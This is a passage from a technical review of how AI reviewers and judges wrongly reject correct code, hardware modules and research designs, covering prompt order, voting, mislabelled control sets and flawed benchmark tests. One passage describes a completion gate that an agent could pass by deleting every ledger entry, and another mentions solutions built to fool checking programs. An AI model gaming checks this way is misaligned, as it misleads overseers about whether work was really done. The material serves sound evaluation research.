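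These percentages are specific to one set-up. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier study, tested three models with the same three kinds of prompt, but only on correct programs. GPT-4o accepted 52.4 percent of the HumanEval solutions under the direct prompt and 11.0 percent under the full one. The 2026 study found 73.8 and 26.8 percent, and Cihan and colleagues found 42 percent with another prompt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval therefore ranged from 42 to 74 percent across the three experiments when the prompt did not ask for a separate justification. Different wording or different versions of the model could account for the gap. Still, in both studies by Jin and Chen, GPT-4o accepted far less correct code under the full prompt than under the direct one.

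In some experiments, the model accepts wrong code more often than it rejects correct code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-turbo rejected 28 percent of correct Java functions but accepted 50 percent of wrong ones. The pattern reversed in Python, where it rejected 54 percent of correct functions and accepted 35 percent of wrong ones. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini rejected 16 percent of correct implementations and accepted 23 percent of incorrect ones. On Mahmud's hardware modules, however, the same model rejected 53.5 percent of correct work and missed 2.6 percent of bugs.

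Outside code, *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of mathematics and general reasoning. For its three best judges, between 60 and 65 percent of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges saw, so it can't be compared directly with a false rejection rate. The other results still show that a model's rejection rate on one kind of code is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

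### What the models object to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by the main fault alleged in each. The alleged fault was a logic error in 48.2 percent of them, typically that the algorithm was wrong or skipped a step, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1 percent added a requirement, 13.2 percent cited a mistake at a boundary and 11.7 percent misread the requirement.

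Mahmud classified 86 false rejections from five of the commercial reviewers, 61 of them from GPT-4.1 mini. Thirty-eight concerned technical details such as bit widths and state encoding. Another 30 were based on supposed requirements for timing, resets and similar conventions, and 15 on objections to legal language features or ways of writing circuits. In the last three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

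An invented requirement can sound reasonable because many real systems have it. One of Mahmud's pairs contains a correct and a defective version of a circuit that detects a pattern in a stream of bits. Gemma 4 flagged the defective version for lacking a pipeline stage, a register that would delay the output by a clock cycle. The correct version has no such stage either, and the line Gemma flagged is the same in both. The benchmark still counted this as a catch because the module under review was defective.

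Misapplied language rules are harder to dismiss, because the rule is real but doesn't apply to the code under review. Mahmud's example is a multiplier that shifts a four-bit number left and stores the result in an eight-bit location. In this kind of assignment, Verilog first widens the number to match the destination, so shifting 10 (binary 1010) by two places correctly gives 40 (binary 00101000). Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly predicted, with a stated confidence of 0.98, that the shift would cut the result to four bits, which would leave 8 (binary 1000).

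Imagined edge cases are inputs or failures that the requirement doesn't cover or that the program already handles. Suppose a function must return the largest number in a non-empty list. A reviewer might reject it for crashing on an empty list, or claim that a loop should use "less than or equal to" where "less than" is correct. Jin and Chen suggest that because boundary bugs are common in real code, models may take this as proof that the program at hand has one.

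Models sometimes also treat matters of style as errors. Crupi and colleagues found that the judge rejected some correct functions as inefficient, although the question was whether they worked. Mahmud's reviewers rejected a correct module for using a construct that SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, permits. Complaints about performance and readability were rare in Jin and Chen's sample, but their full prompt told the models to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which may have discouraged such complaints.

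All of these categories describe what a model wrote to justify a rejection, which may differ from what caused it. In Jin and Chen's prompts and in Mahmud's default prompt, the model gave its verdict before its reason. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. In 93 percent of the 61 cases where GPT-4o's own explanation contradicted its verdict, the model had rejected the code and then defended it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it had mostly accepted the code and then described faults in it.

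### Bugs caught for a false reason

A false belief can also lead a model to reject a module that is defective for another reason. In one of Mahmud's defective modules, the reset takes effect immediately, although the specification requires everything to happen on the clock signal. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of the legal SystemVerilog construct described above, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the construct but overlooked the reset, the only bug it missed in the benchmark. The scoring credited both GPT models with a catch, and only their verdicts on correct modules could reveal their false belief.

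To find out how common this was, Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections of defective modules. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, without being told which reviewer had written it. They classified each explanation as naming the real defect, describing one that did not exist, or being too vague to judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled most disagreements, and a human checked every explanation that the judges had labelled false.

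The judges found that 1,234 explanations, or 94 percent, named the real defect. Fifty alleged a non-existent one, and the human check confirmed 48 of those. Most of the false explanations came from three reviewers, with twelve from Llama, nine from GPT-4.1 and eight from GPT-4.1 mini. Llama rejected 74 percent of the defective modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent of them. The judges rated explanations from their own model families more favourably, by up to 9 points for Sonnet, so Mahmud used models from different companies.

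Jin and Chen made a similar check on buggy programs that models had correctly rejected. Under the full prompt, at least 91 percent of the explanations described the right symptom, such as a wrong output, for every model and benchmark. Between 38 and 75 percent named the right type of bug, which probably understates how often the models were right. In the example they give, a program counts digits but stops its loop when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, while the benchmark labelled it a misused value.

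A control set can show how often a reviewer reports faults where none exist. It can't show whether the reviewer's reasons are sound when it catches a real defect, since the set contains no defects. The two reviewers that rejected more than half of Mahmud's correct modules were also among the three with the most false explanations.

### Reasoning before and after the verdict

In Jin and Chen's 2026 study, asking models for an explanation and a fix increased false rejections, but Mahmud reduced them by having models reason first. The order in which the models wrote their answers explains much of the apparent conflict.

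A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't change the verdict. The table compares the prompts, using GPT-4o's results on HumanEval from Jin and Chen and GPT-4.1's results on Verilog from Mahmud.

| Prompt | What the model writes, in order | Correct code not accepted |
|---|---|---|
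| Jin and Chen 2026, direct | verdict | 26.2% |
| Jin and Chen 2026, explanation | verdict, reason | 58.5% |
| Jin and Chen 2026, full | verdict, reason, fix | 73.2% |
| Jin and Chen 2025, direct | verdict | 47.6% |
| Jin and Chen 2025, behavioural comparison | required behaviour, actual behaviour, comparison and verdict | 14.6% |
| Mahmud, default | verdict, confidence, reason | 58.8% |
| Mahmud, reason first | step-by-step trace, verdict, confidence | 19.3% |

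The full prompt in Jin and Chen's 2026 study, as printed, first tells the model to check the code and answer only yes or no, then asks for a justification and a fix. The study therefore tests what happens when a model expects to explain and repair the code later. It doesn't test the effect of reasoning before a decision, although Jin and Chen compare the prompt to methods in which a model reasons step by step before deciding.

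The 2025 study included two prompts that put the analysis first. In one, the model listed the obligations in the requirement and checked the code against each of them. In the other, the behavioural comparison, it described what the program should do and what the code did, then compared the two. Neither prompt asked for a fix. Across the two prompts, three models and three benchmarks, the models accepted more correct code than under the direct prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons, less in three and the same amount in one. Jin and Chen used no buggy programs in that study, so the results can't show how much of the improvement was just greater leniency.

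The default prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. The reason-first prompt reversed the order and also told the model to trace signals and timing step by step. To find out which change mattered, Mahmud tested each one separately on the three models that had improved most. Each cell gives the share of correct modules rejected, followed by the share of bugs missed.

| Order | Told to trace the logic? | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
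|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | No | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
| Verdict first | Yes | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
| Reason first | No | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Reason first | Yes | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

Telling a model to trace the logic after its verdict roughly tripled the length of the answer without a consistent benefit. This agrees with Jin and Chen's finding that later explanations don't make verdicts more reliable. Putting the reason before the verdict lowered the false rejection rate by 11 to 30 percentage points even without the tracing instruction, and adding that instruction lowered it further.

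Part of the gain for the two GPT models came from their becoming more lenient. GPT-4.1 missed 2 bugs under the default prompt and 10 under the reason-first prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini went from 3 to 16. But the summed score also rose, from 0.39 to 0.72 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.44 to 0.68 for GPT-4.1 mini, so both also became better at telling good modules from bad ones. Gemma's false rejections fell by more than half with no increase in missed bugs. Llama, which Mahmud left out of the four-way comparison, mostly traded false rejections for missed bugs. Its false rejection rate fell from 41.2 to 28.9 percent, while the share of bugs it missed rose from 26.3 to 36.0 percent.

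The other reviewers benefited less. Among the seven that already wrote long answers, the false rejection rate never changed by more than 5.3 points, and it rose slightly for three. Some of these models reason before they write any visible answer, so the position of the verdict in the output matters less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also often ignored the required format and wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, so comparing the two orders requires checking the model's actual output as well as the prompt.

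In fifteen of Mahmud's default responses, the model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and then reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma accepted a module that was supposed to compute XNOR, the inverse of XOR, then worked out in its explanation that the module computed XOR and called it buggy. The reason-first prompt led to the right verdict in all fifteen cases.

It is unclear how a request for a fix can affect a verdict that the model writes before the fix. The model reads the whole prompt before it answers, and a prompt that mentions repairs may suggest that the code needs some. Jin and Chen propose that models become biased towards assuming defects when they must justify and patch the code, and they acknowledge that a longer prompt may signal different standards for the review. They didn't test these explanations separately.

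The two studies support putting the reasoning first for models that would otherwise answer briefly. They don't show what happens if the model reasons, gives a verdict and only then writes a fix, because Mahmud's prompts prohibited repairs. They also tested different models, and one used Python while the other used Verilog. A team that wants to change its prompt can run the same control set with both orders, and include some defective artefacts to check whether the reviewer catches fewer of them.

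On other tasks, the order of justification and verdict matters less or has the opposite effect. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that putting the justification first in fact-checking raised accuracy from 69.7 to 72.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 89.5 to 88.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. The paper attributes the small differences partly to the simplicity of the task, which may let a model decide without much deliberation. On open-ended tasks, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that a verdict followed by a critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Tracing a circuit through several clock cycles takes more intermediate steps than many such judgements. This could explain why hardware reviewers benefit more from reasoning first, though none of these papers tests that.

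### Why repeated votes did not help

Another common remedy is to ask a model the same question several times and take the majority verdict. This works well when errors are random. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects each correct module with a probability of 0.3, independently on each pass. The probability that at least three of five passes reject it is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

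Voting would then cut the false rejection rate from 30 to about 16 percent. Mahmud took five samples per module from GPT-5.4 at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answers vary. Its false rejection rate was 28.9 percent in the original single pass and 29.8 percent after the vote. Claude Haiku's overall accuracy fell from 97.4 to 96.1 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed at 93.4 percent.

GPT-5.4 tended to repeat its errors. It gave the same verdict all five times on 212 of the 228 modules, and that verdict was wrong on 28 of them. If it misapplies a rule about bit widths on one pass, it is likely to do so again on the next. Majority voting can make this kind of error more likely. If the reviewer has a 90 percent chance of rejecting a module on a single pass, a majority vote over five passes has a 99 percent chance of rejecting it.

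The models' stated confidence doesn't reliably identify these errors either. Gemma reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts under the default prompt, but 48 of them were wrong.

Different models are less likely to share a misunderstanding. A majority vote among Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b was right on 98.2 percent of modules, compared with 97.4 percent for the best single reviewer. However, Mahmud picked that trio after seeing the results. When the models were chosen on one part of the data and tested on another, the vote only equalled the best single reviewer.

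The rule for combining two models' verdicts also affects how many correct modules they reject. When a module failed only if both Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it, the pair rejected one correct module and missed four bugs. When a rejection by either Haiku or Gemini 3.8 Flash was enough, that pair missed no bugs but rejected 16 correct modules. A team can also simulate only the modules on which two models disagree. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were right about 217 of them, which would leave nine to simulate.

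Mahmud also showed reviewers both modules of a pair and asked which was correct. Most models did better at this than at judging the modules separately, but Llama changed its choice on 20 of the 114 pairs when Mahmud swapped the order of the modules. In practice, reviewers also seldom have a known correct version for comparison.

### Running the proposed fix as evidence

Jin and Chen use the fixes that models propose under the full prompt to check the models' rejections. If a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. A fix that changes nothing relevant suggests that the original had no fault. In the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list, a model might add a check for empty lists. The requirement excludes empty lists, so both versions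 would give the same results on every valid input, and the filter would overturn the rejection.

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Accepts the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix introduced a fault |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, then keeps the rejection if the case is still unresolved |

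The filter greatly reduced false rejections and slightly increased missed bugs. These are averages over the five models:

| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before and after | Buggy programs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The improvement was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP, where the false rejection rate fell from 90.8 to 23.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 46.0 to 8.7 percent on HumanEval. Missed bugs increased because the filter sometimes accepted a buggy program that passed every available test. Jin and Chen saw this most clearly on QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow.

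The experiment probably overstates what the filter would achieve in ordinary reviews. Its tests include the benchmark's own, which the reference solutions should normally pass, so the filter has strong evidence in favour of the programs it is meant to rescue. Many of the remaining false rejections must then come from other sources, such as generated tests that are stricter than the requirement or rejections without a usable fix. Jin and Chen recognise that weak tests can let bugs through and that GPT-4o may write tests that are too strict. In a project without trusted tests, the filter would depend entirely on the generated ones. If a team does have trusted tests, it can run them on the original program without waiting for the reviewer to propose a fix.

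## What evidence makes an artefact "verified good"?

Several of the studies in the last section treated HumanEval's reference solutions as correct and counted every rejection of them as an error. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found defects in 18 of those 164 solutions, or 11 percent. They wrote their own solution to every problem, generated hundreds of extra inputs for each and compared the two solutions' outputs. Ten of the defective solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow on inputs of reasonable size.

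One of the ten was supposed to check dates. For months with 30 days, it should reject any day below 1 or above 30. But the condition is missing a pair of brackets, and Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the line rejects any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December. None of the benchmark's original tests exposed the error.

A reviewer that rejects a defective reference solution is right, but a study that assumes the reference is correct counts this as a false rejection. In Jin and Chen's 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 43 of the 164 HumanEval solutions under the direct prompt, or 26.2 percent. If the experiment used the original solutions and the model rejected all 18 defective ones, it wrongly rejected only 25 of the 146 good solutions, or 17 percent. The same correction would lower GPT-4o's rate under the full prompt only from 73 to 70 percent, so faulty references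 can't explain the worst results.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | The artefact gives the expected results on the tested inputs | The fault lies elsewhere, or the expected result is wrong |
| Formal proof or equivalence check | The artefact satisfies a formal statement, or matches a reference, on every input covered | The statement or the reference differs from the written requirement |
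| Independent expert agreement | Several qualified people examined the artefact and judged it good | They overlook the same fault or misread the requirement in the same way |
| Long use without reported faults | Users have not reported a fault in the ways they use the artefact | The fault is silent, or lies in a part that people rarely use |
| Correctness by construction | The artefact comes from a good one through a change that should keep it good | The change affects something that the requirement covers |

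Tests can miss a fault even when each check is sensible. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies gates, the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. In one task, the agent had to repair a financial ledger, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every entry. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

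A test can also have the wrong expected answer. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of code-writing models, describes a function meant to check whether every item in a list is empty. One test passes only if the function returns "true" for a list whose first item is not empty, so every correct solution fails. A control set limited to solutions that pass this test would contain no correct ones.

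A formal proof covers every input within its assumptions, including inputs nobody thought to test. An equivalence check can show that a program gives the same output as a reference on all inputs, but it doesn't detect errors in the reference. A program equivalent to HumanEval's date checker would also reject 31 December, and the reference circuit that contradicted its specification in Mahmud's benchmark would pass a check against itself. A proof can also assume something that isn't true of the running software. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one of their own propositions assumed a limit that their software declared but did not enforce.

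Experts can weigh requirements that are hard to turn into tests, but they often disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62 percent). None of the developers maintained the software, so even a unanimous verdict was an outsider's judgement of what the maintainers wanted. A team that admits only unanimous cases will have more reliable labels, but may leave out the good work that is hardest for an automated reviewer to judge.

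Long use is better evidence against some faults than others. If a popular function crashes on ordinary input, someone will probably report it. But a gate that approves bad work produces the same success message as one that approves good work, so users have no reason to complain. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped to users, including the ledger gate, which had been in three releases.

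In correctness by construction, a team might take a verified function and rename its variables or reorder lines that don't depend on each other. The new version should be as good as the old one, unless, for example, another program looks up one of those variables by name. Bhardwaj and colleagues had the reverse problem with one of the edits they used to make defective artefacts. It emptied the body of every function, which they expected to ruin any program. But one task required only that a set of tests contain no hard-coded pauses, and the edit had removed them, so the gate was right to accept the result and the "defective" label was wrong.

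Evidence from two sources is most useful when the sources are unlikely to share a mistake. If the same engineer writes the tests and reads the code, one misreading of the requirement can affect both checks. The same problem can occur when a language model writes both a patch and its tests, as Wu and colleagues point out.

### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited 877 patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real Python projects. The benchmark had counted all 877 as correct, but it runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed.

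They then had a language model write tests on which the tool's patch and the developers' own patch would behave differently. It succeeded for 260 patches, including 45 of the 68 that had already failed. One of the 260 was for SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point in a particular mode. The tool's patch turned off the check in that mode. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but the library now accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

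A difference from the developers' patch isn't necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly incorrect. Adding the 23 patches that only the developers' tests had exposed gives about 97, or 11 percent of all 877. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31 percent. There may also be faults that neither method found.

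These tools are old, and patches from current ones may be better or worse. Still, a control set filled with patches that passed only a narrow selection of tests will probably contain some defective ones. Labels can also be wrong in collections that researchers have used for years. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 257 patches labelled correct for bugs in Java programs. Generated tests revealed 16 discrepancies, and inspection found that ten were mislabelled patches and six were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from inputs that the program was never meant to handle, or from quirks in the reference patch.

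Adding tests can make a control set worse if the tests enforce quirks of the reference solution. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen SWE-bench's tests, inspected all 500 tasks and found that its new tests for 53 of them depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. It revised or removed those tests. Such tests could exclude valid variants, leaving a control set of work that closely resembles the reference. That set might not reveal a reviewer's tendency to reject unfamiliar but correct solutions.

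### When the specification is incomplete

The function in the earlier largest-number example crashes on an empty list. If the requirement didn't mention empty lists, an engineer who assumes that callers never pass one would label the function good, while a reviewer that allows for them would reject it. More testing can't settle this, because the two verdicts depend on different readings of the requirement. Counting the rejection as false would penalise the reviewer for raising a reasonable question.

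Gaps like this are common. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the same benchmark, which found that 10 percent of the issue descriptions lacked information needed to solve the task, such as a required name or an exact string. Liu and colleagues added explicit input conditions, such as "n must be greater than 0", to 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Such a condition would settle the empty-list dispute if both the reviewer and the people who verify the function could see it.

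The team should add any missing conditions to the specification before it runs the reviewer. If it waits until it has read the objections, it can word the conditions so that the reviewer is always wrong. The specification only needs to cover what determines whether this artefact is good. If the team can't agree on a condition, it can exclude the artefact and report how many artefacts it excluded for this reason.

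### How wrong labels change the measured rate

Let *e* be the share of the control set that is really defective, *f* the reviewer's true false rejection rate and *c* its catch rate on the defective items. If the reviewer never abstains, it accepts a share 1 − *f* of the good artefacts and 1 − *c* of the defective ones. The observed acceptance rate is therefore:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

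With *e* = 5 percent, *f* = 5 percent and *c* = 90 percent, this is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075. The measured false rejection rate is 9.25 percent, nearly double the true rate. Subtracting the formula from 1 and rearranging it gives a simpler expression for that measured rate:

*f* + *e*(*c* − *f*)

The second term, the distortion, equals the share of wrong labels multiplied by *c* − *f*, which is Youden's score for the reviewer on these artefacts. Wrong labels therefore distort the scores of good reviewers most. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect reviewer, which rejects every defective item and nothing else, would get a measured false rejection rate of 5 percent.

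The distortion can also reverse the ranking of two reviewers. On the same control set, a second reviewer that rejects 7 percent of good work but catches only 30 percent of defects would have a measured rate of 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.23 = 8.15 percent. It would appear less prone to over-rejection than the first reviewer, although it rejects more good work.

If the team can estimate *e* and *c*, it can solve for the true rate:

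*f* = (measured rate − *ec*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

The value of *c* is hard to estimate because the defects left in a control set have already got past the team's verification, so they are probably harder to spot than ordinary bugs. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of ordinary bugs but only 50 percent of these, and *e* and *f* are still 5 percent, the measured rate is 7.25 percent. Correcting that rate with *c* set to 90 percent would give 2.9 percent, well below the true rate of 5 percent. Finding and removing the wrong labels is safer than adjusting for them afterwards.

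### Labels that depend on the reviewer

A reviewer's objections can help find wrong labels, but they must not determine the labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for missed defects. If someone plants defects in artefacts and then discards every defect the gate misses, on the grounds that it can't have been real, the gate's miss rate will be zero, however bad the gate is. Similarly, if a team removes every artefact its reviewer rejects, the reviewer will accept 100 percent of what remains.

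The same dependence can enter when the team collects the artefacts. If a project merges only changes that its AI reviewer has approved, a control set of merged changes will contain no work that the reviewer rejected at the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues' false rejection test has a version of this weakness. The gates accepted all 62 harmlessly altered artefacts, but the researchers acknowledge that each one was made from work the gate had already accepted. The result is therefore little evidence about good work that a gate would have rejected from the start.

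They had found such cases by hand. One gate rejected a valid punctuation mark in commit messages, and another rejected valid spacing in lists of software dependencies. The gates' documentation mentioned neither restriction, although it disclosed three of the four cases of a gate being too lenient. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is plausible because someone who writes a check knows some of the faults it will miss and may never have thought of the valid work it will reject. This is a reason to have someone other than the reviewer's developer assemble the control set.

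To keep labels independent, Bhardwaj and colleagues assigned each one based on the edit they were about to make, before any gate ran. An automated test also stopped their edit-generating code from importing a gate, reading its source or running it. They note that no such test can erase their own memory of the gates.

### Checking the rejections

A team can investigate disputed labels without letting the reviewer set them by following these steps:

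1. Before the run, record each artefact's requirement, label and supporting evidence, and do not change them during the run.
2. After the run, collect every artefact that any reviewer rejected, and mix in a random sample of those that all the reviewers accepted.
3. Give them to people who neither built the reviewers nor made the original labels. Withhold the verdicts and objections. For each artefact, they answer "good", "defective" or "requirement unclear", and they support "defective" with a specific counterexample, such as a permitted input that produces a wrong output.
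4. Show them the objections. They may change an answer if an objection leads them to a real fault, but they must record the reason.
5. Apply the revised labels to all the reviewers and report the results before and after the revision.

Suppose a control set has 400 artefacts, 20 of them defective, and the reviewer has the same rates as in the first example. It rejects 19 good artefacts and 18 defective ones, so the measured rate is 37 out of 400, or 9.25 percent. If the adjudicators check only the rejections and make no mistakes, they remove the 18 defective artefacts, leaving 19 rejections out of 382, or 4.97 percent. The two defective artefacts that the reviewer accepted remain in the set, but they barely change the result, since the true rate is 5 percent.

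Mistakes by the adjudicators matter more. If they believe a convincing but false objection in five of the 19 cases, the rate falls to 14 out of 377, or 3.7 percent. When they look only at rejections, such mistakes can only make the reviewer look better. Including a sample of accepted artefacts keeps the adjudicators from assuming that every artefact was rejected, and shows how readily they condemn work to which no reviewer objected. In this example, only two of the 363 accepted artefacts are defective, so adjudicators who condemned six out of a sample of 60 would almost certainly be too strict.

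Bhardwaj and colleagues had to adjudicate labels when they tried a new kind of planted defect on gates they had stopped changing. The gates accepted 21 of 67 supposedly defective artefacts. The researchers checked all 21 against the written requirements and found that seven were mislabelled, including the one about hard-coded pauses. Removing those seven lowered the false acceptance rate from 31.3 percent to 14 out of 60, or 23.3 percent. They did not check the 46 artefacts the gates had rejected. If five of those were also mislabelled, the rate would be 14 out of 55, or 25.5 percent.

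Some disputes will stay unresolved. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain cases visible instead of forcing them into "correct" or "incorrect". In the 400-artefact example, suppose three of the 19 remaining rejections depend on an unclear requirement. The false rejection rate is 5.0 percent if the team counts these three as false rejections and 4.2 percent if it leaves them out. The team can report both rates.

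### Work with no fact of correctness

A research design can nearly always be improved, and experts may disagree about whether a weakness is serious enough to reject it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker label, which marks one version of a design only as worse than another. Language models reconstruct an experimental proposal from a prominent machine-learning paper, then make a copy with one added flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and the edit changes about 2 percent of the text. The label is right as long as the edit makes the copy less sound, even if the original isn't sound itself.

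Even this weaker claim needs checking. People with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and consequential. They confirmed 166 pairs. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had got wrong, so Ebadian and colleagues reweighted the results and estimated that 86 percent of the benchmark's 1,858 pairs are valid (95 percent interval: 81 to 91 percent).

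The validators confirmed only 66 percent of the pairs that the three strongest models in this check had all failed, so some of the models' apparent errors were probably errors in the labels. For most of the unconfirmed pairs, the validators agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. For example, they saw it as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

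Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders in 77.9 percent of pairs. Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100, which is closer to ordinary reviewing. They counted a pair as correct if the original scored higher. Every model did worse with separate scores than with side-by-side choices, by 4 to 19 percentage points depending on the comparison. Opus 5 was right on 68.8 percent of pairs when scoring separately.

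Both tests depend only on which of the two designs scores higher, so neither measures over-rejection. Suppose one reviewer gives every original 70 and every flawed copy 60, while another gives them 40 and 30. Both rank every pair correctly, but with a pass mark of 50, the first accepts every design and the second rejects every one. To calculate a false rejection rate, someone has to decide which designs deserve to pass, as conference reviewers did for SoundnessBench.

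## Which correct artefacts should the set contain?

Benchmarks usually supply one reference solution per task, but a control set built only from these can't show whether a reviewer rejects other correct solutions. The tests in SWE-bench reject many such solutions.

### Tests written for a single patch

SWE-bench checks each solution with tests that a project's developers wrote alongside their fix. The reference solution is the developers' own patch, which passes these tests, so a control set of reference patches would show no false rejections.

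OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't request. The remaining seven had other faults.

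In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignored the type hints in the code. The reference patch adds a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name. The description never mentions the name, so a solution that does the same job under a different name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another task, the developers' patch fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

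OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 percent of all 500, and they had passed an earlier check in which three experts examined every task.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. A review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

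Over-rejection accounts for only part of that figure. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was that the tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that are too narrow.

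OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers write them to check one particular change and have no reason to allow for every other solution. The reference patch and the tests therefore share assumptions, which only a correct solution from someone else can expose.

### Reference solutions, cosmetic variants and alternatives

In VerifierBench, AI agents write programs that check other agents' work. Each of its 222 tasks includes several valid solutions. In 95 tasks, the program checks the functions an agent called and their arguments. In 80 "state" tasks, it checks the agent's actions or their result, such as a change to a customer's order. In the other 47, it checks a software patch.

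The 1,566 valid solutions consist of 222 reference solutions, 840 cosmetic variants that change only formatting or other irrelevant details, and 504 alternative solutions that use a different implementation or sequence of actions. Yin and colleagues also made 3,427 invalid solutions, including unfinished work, near misses and attempts to fool the checking program.

One of the tasks shows how a variant can expose an error in a checker that the reference solution does not. An agent had to request several analyses of DNA sequences using a function with an optional argument for the type of mutation. The documented default was "insertion", but the checking program written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing argument as an empty string. It accepted the reference solution, which spelled out every argument, but rejected four of the nine valid solutions because they relied on the default.

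Nineteen models wrote checking programs in the same agent framework. Their programs accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of invalid ones. The table shows seven of the models. Its first two columns of figures are averages over tasks, and the other three pool all solutions of each kind.

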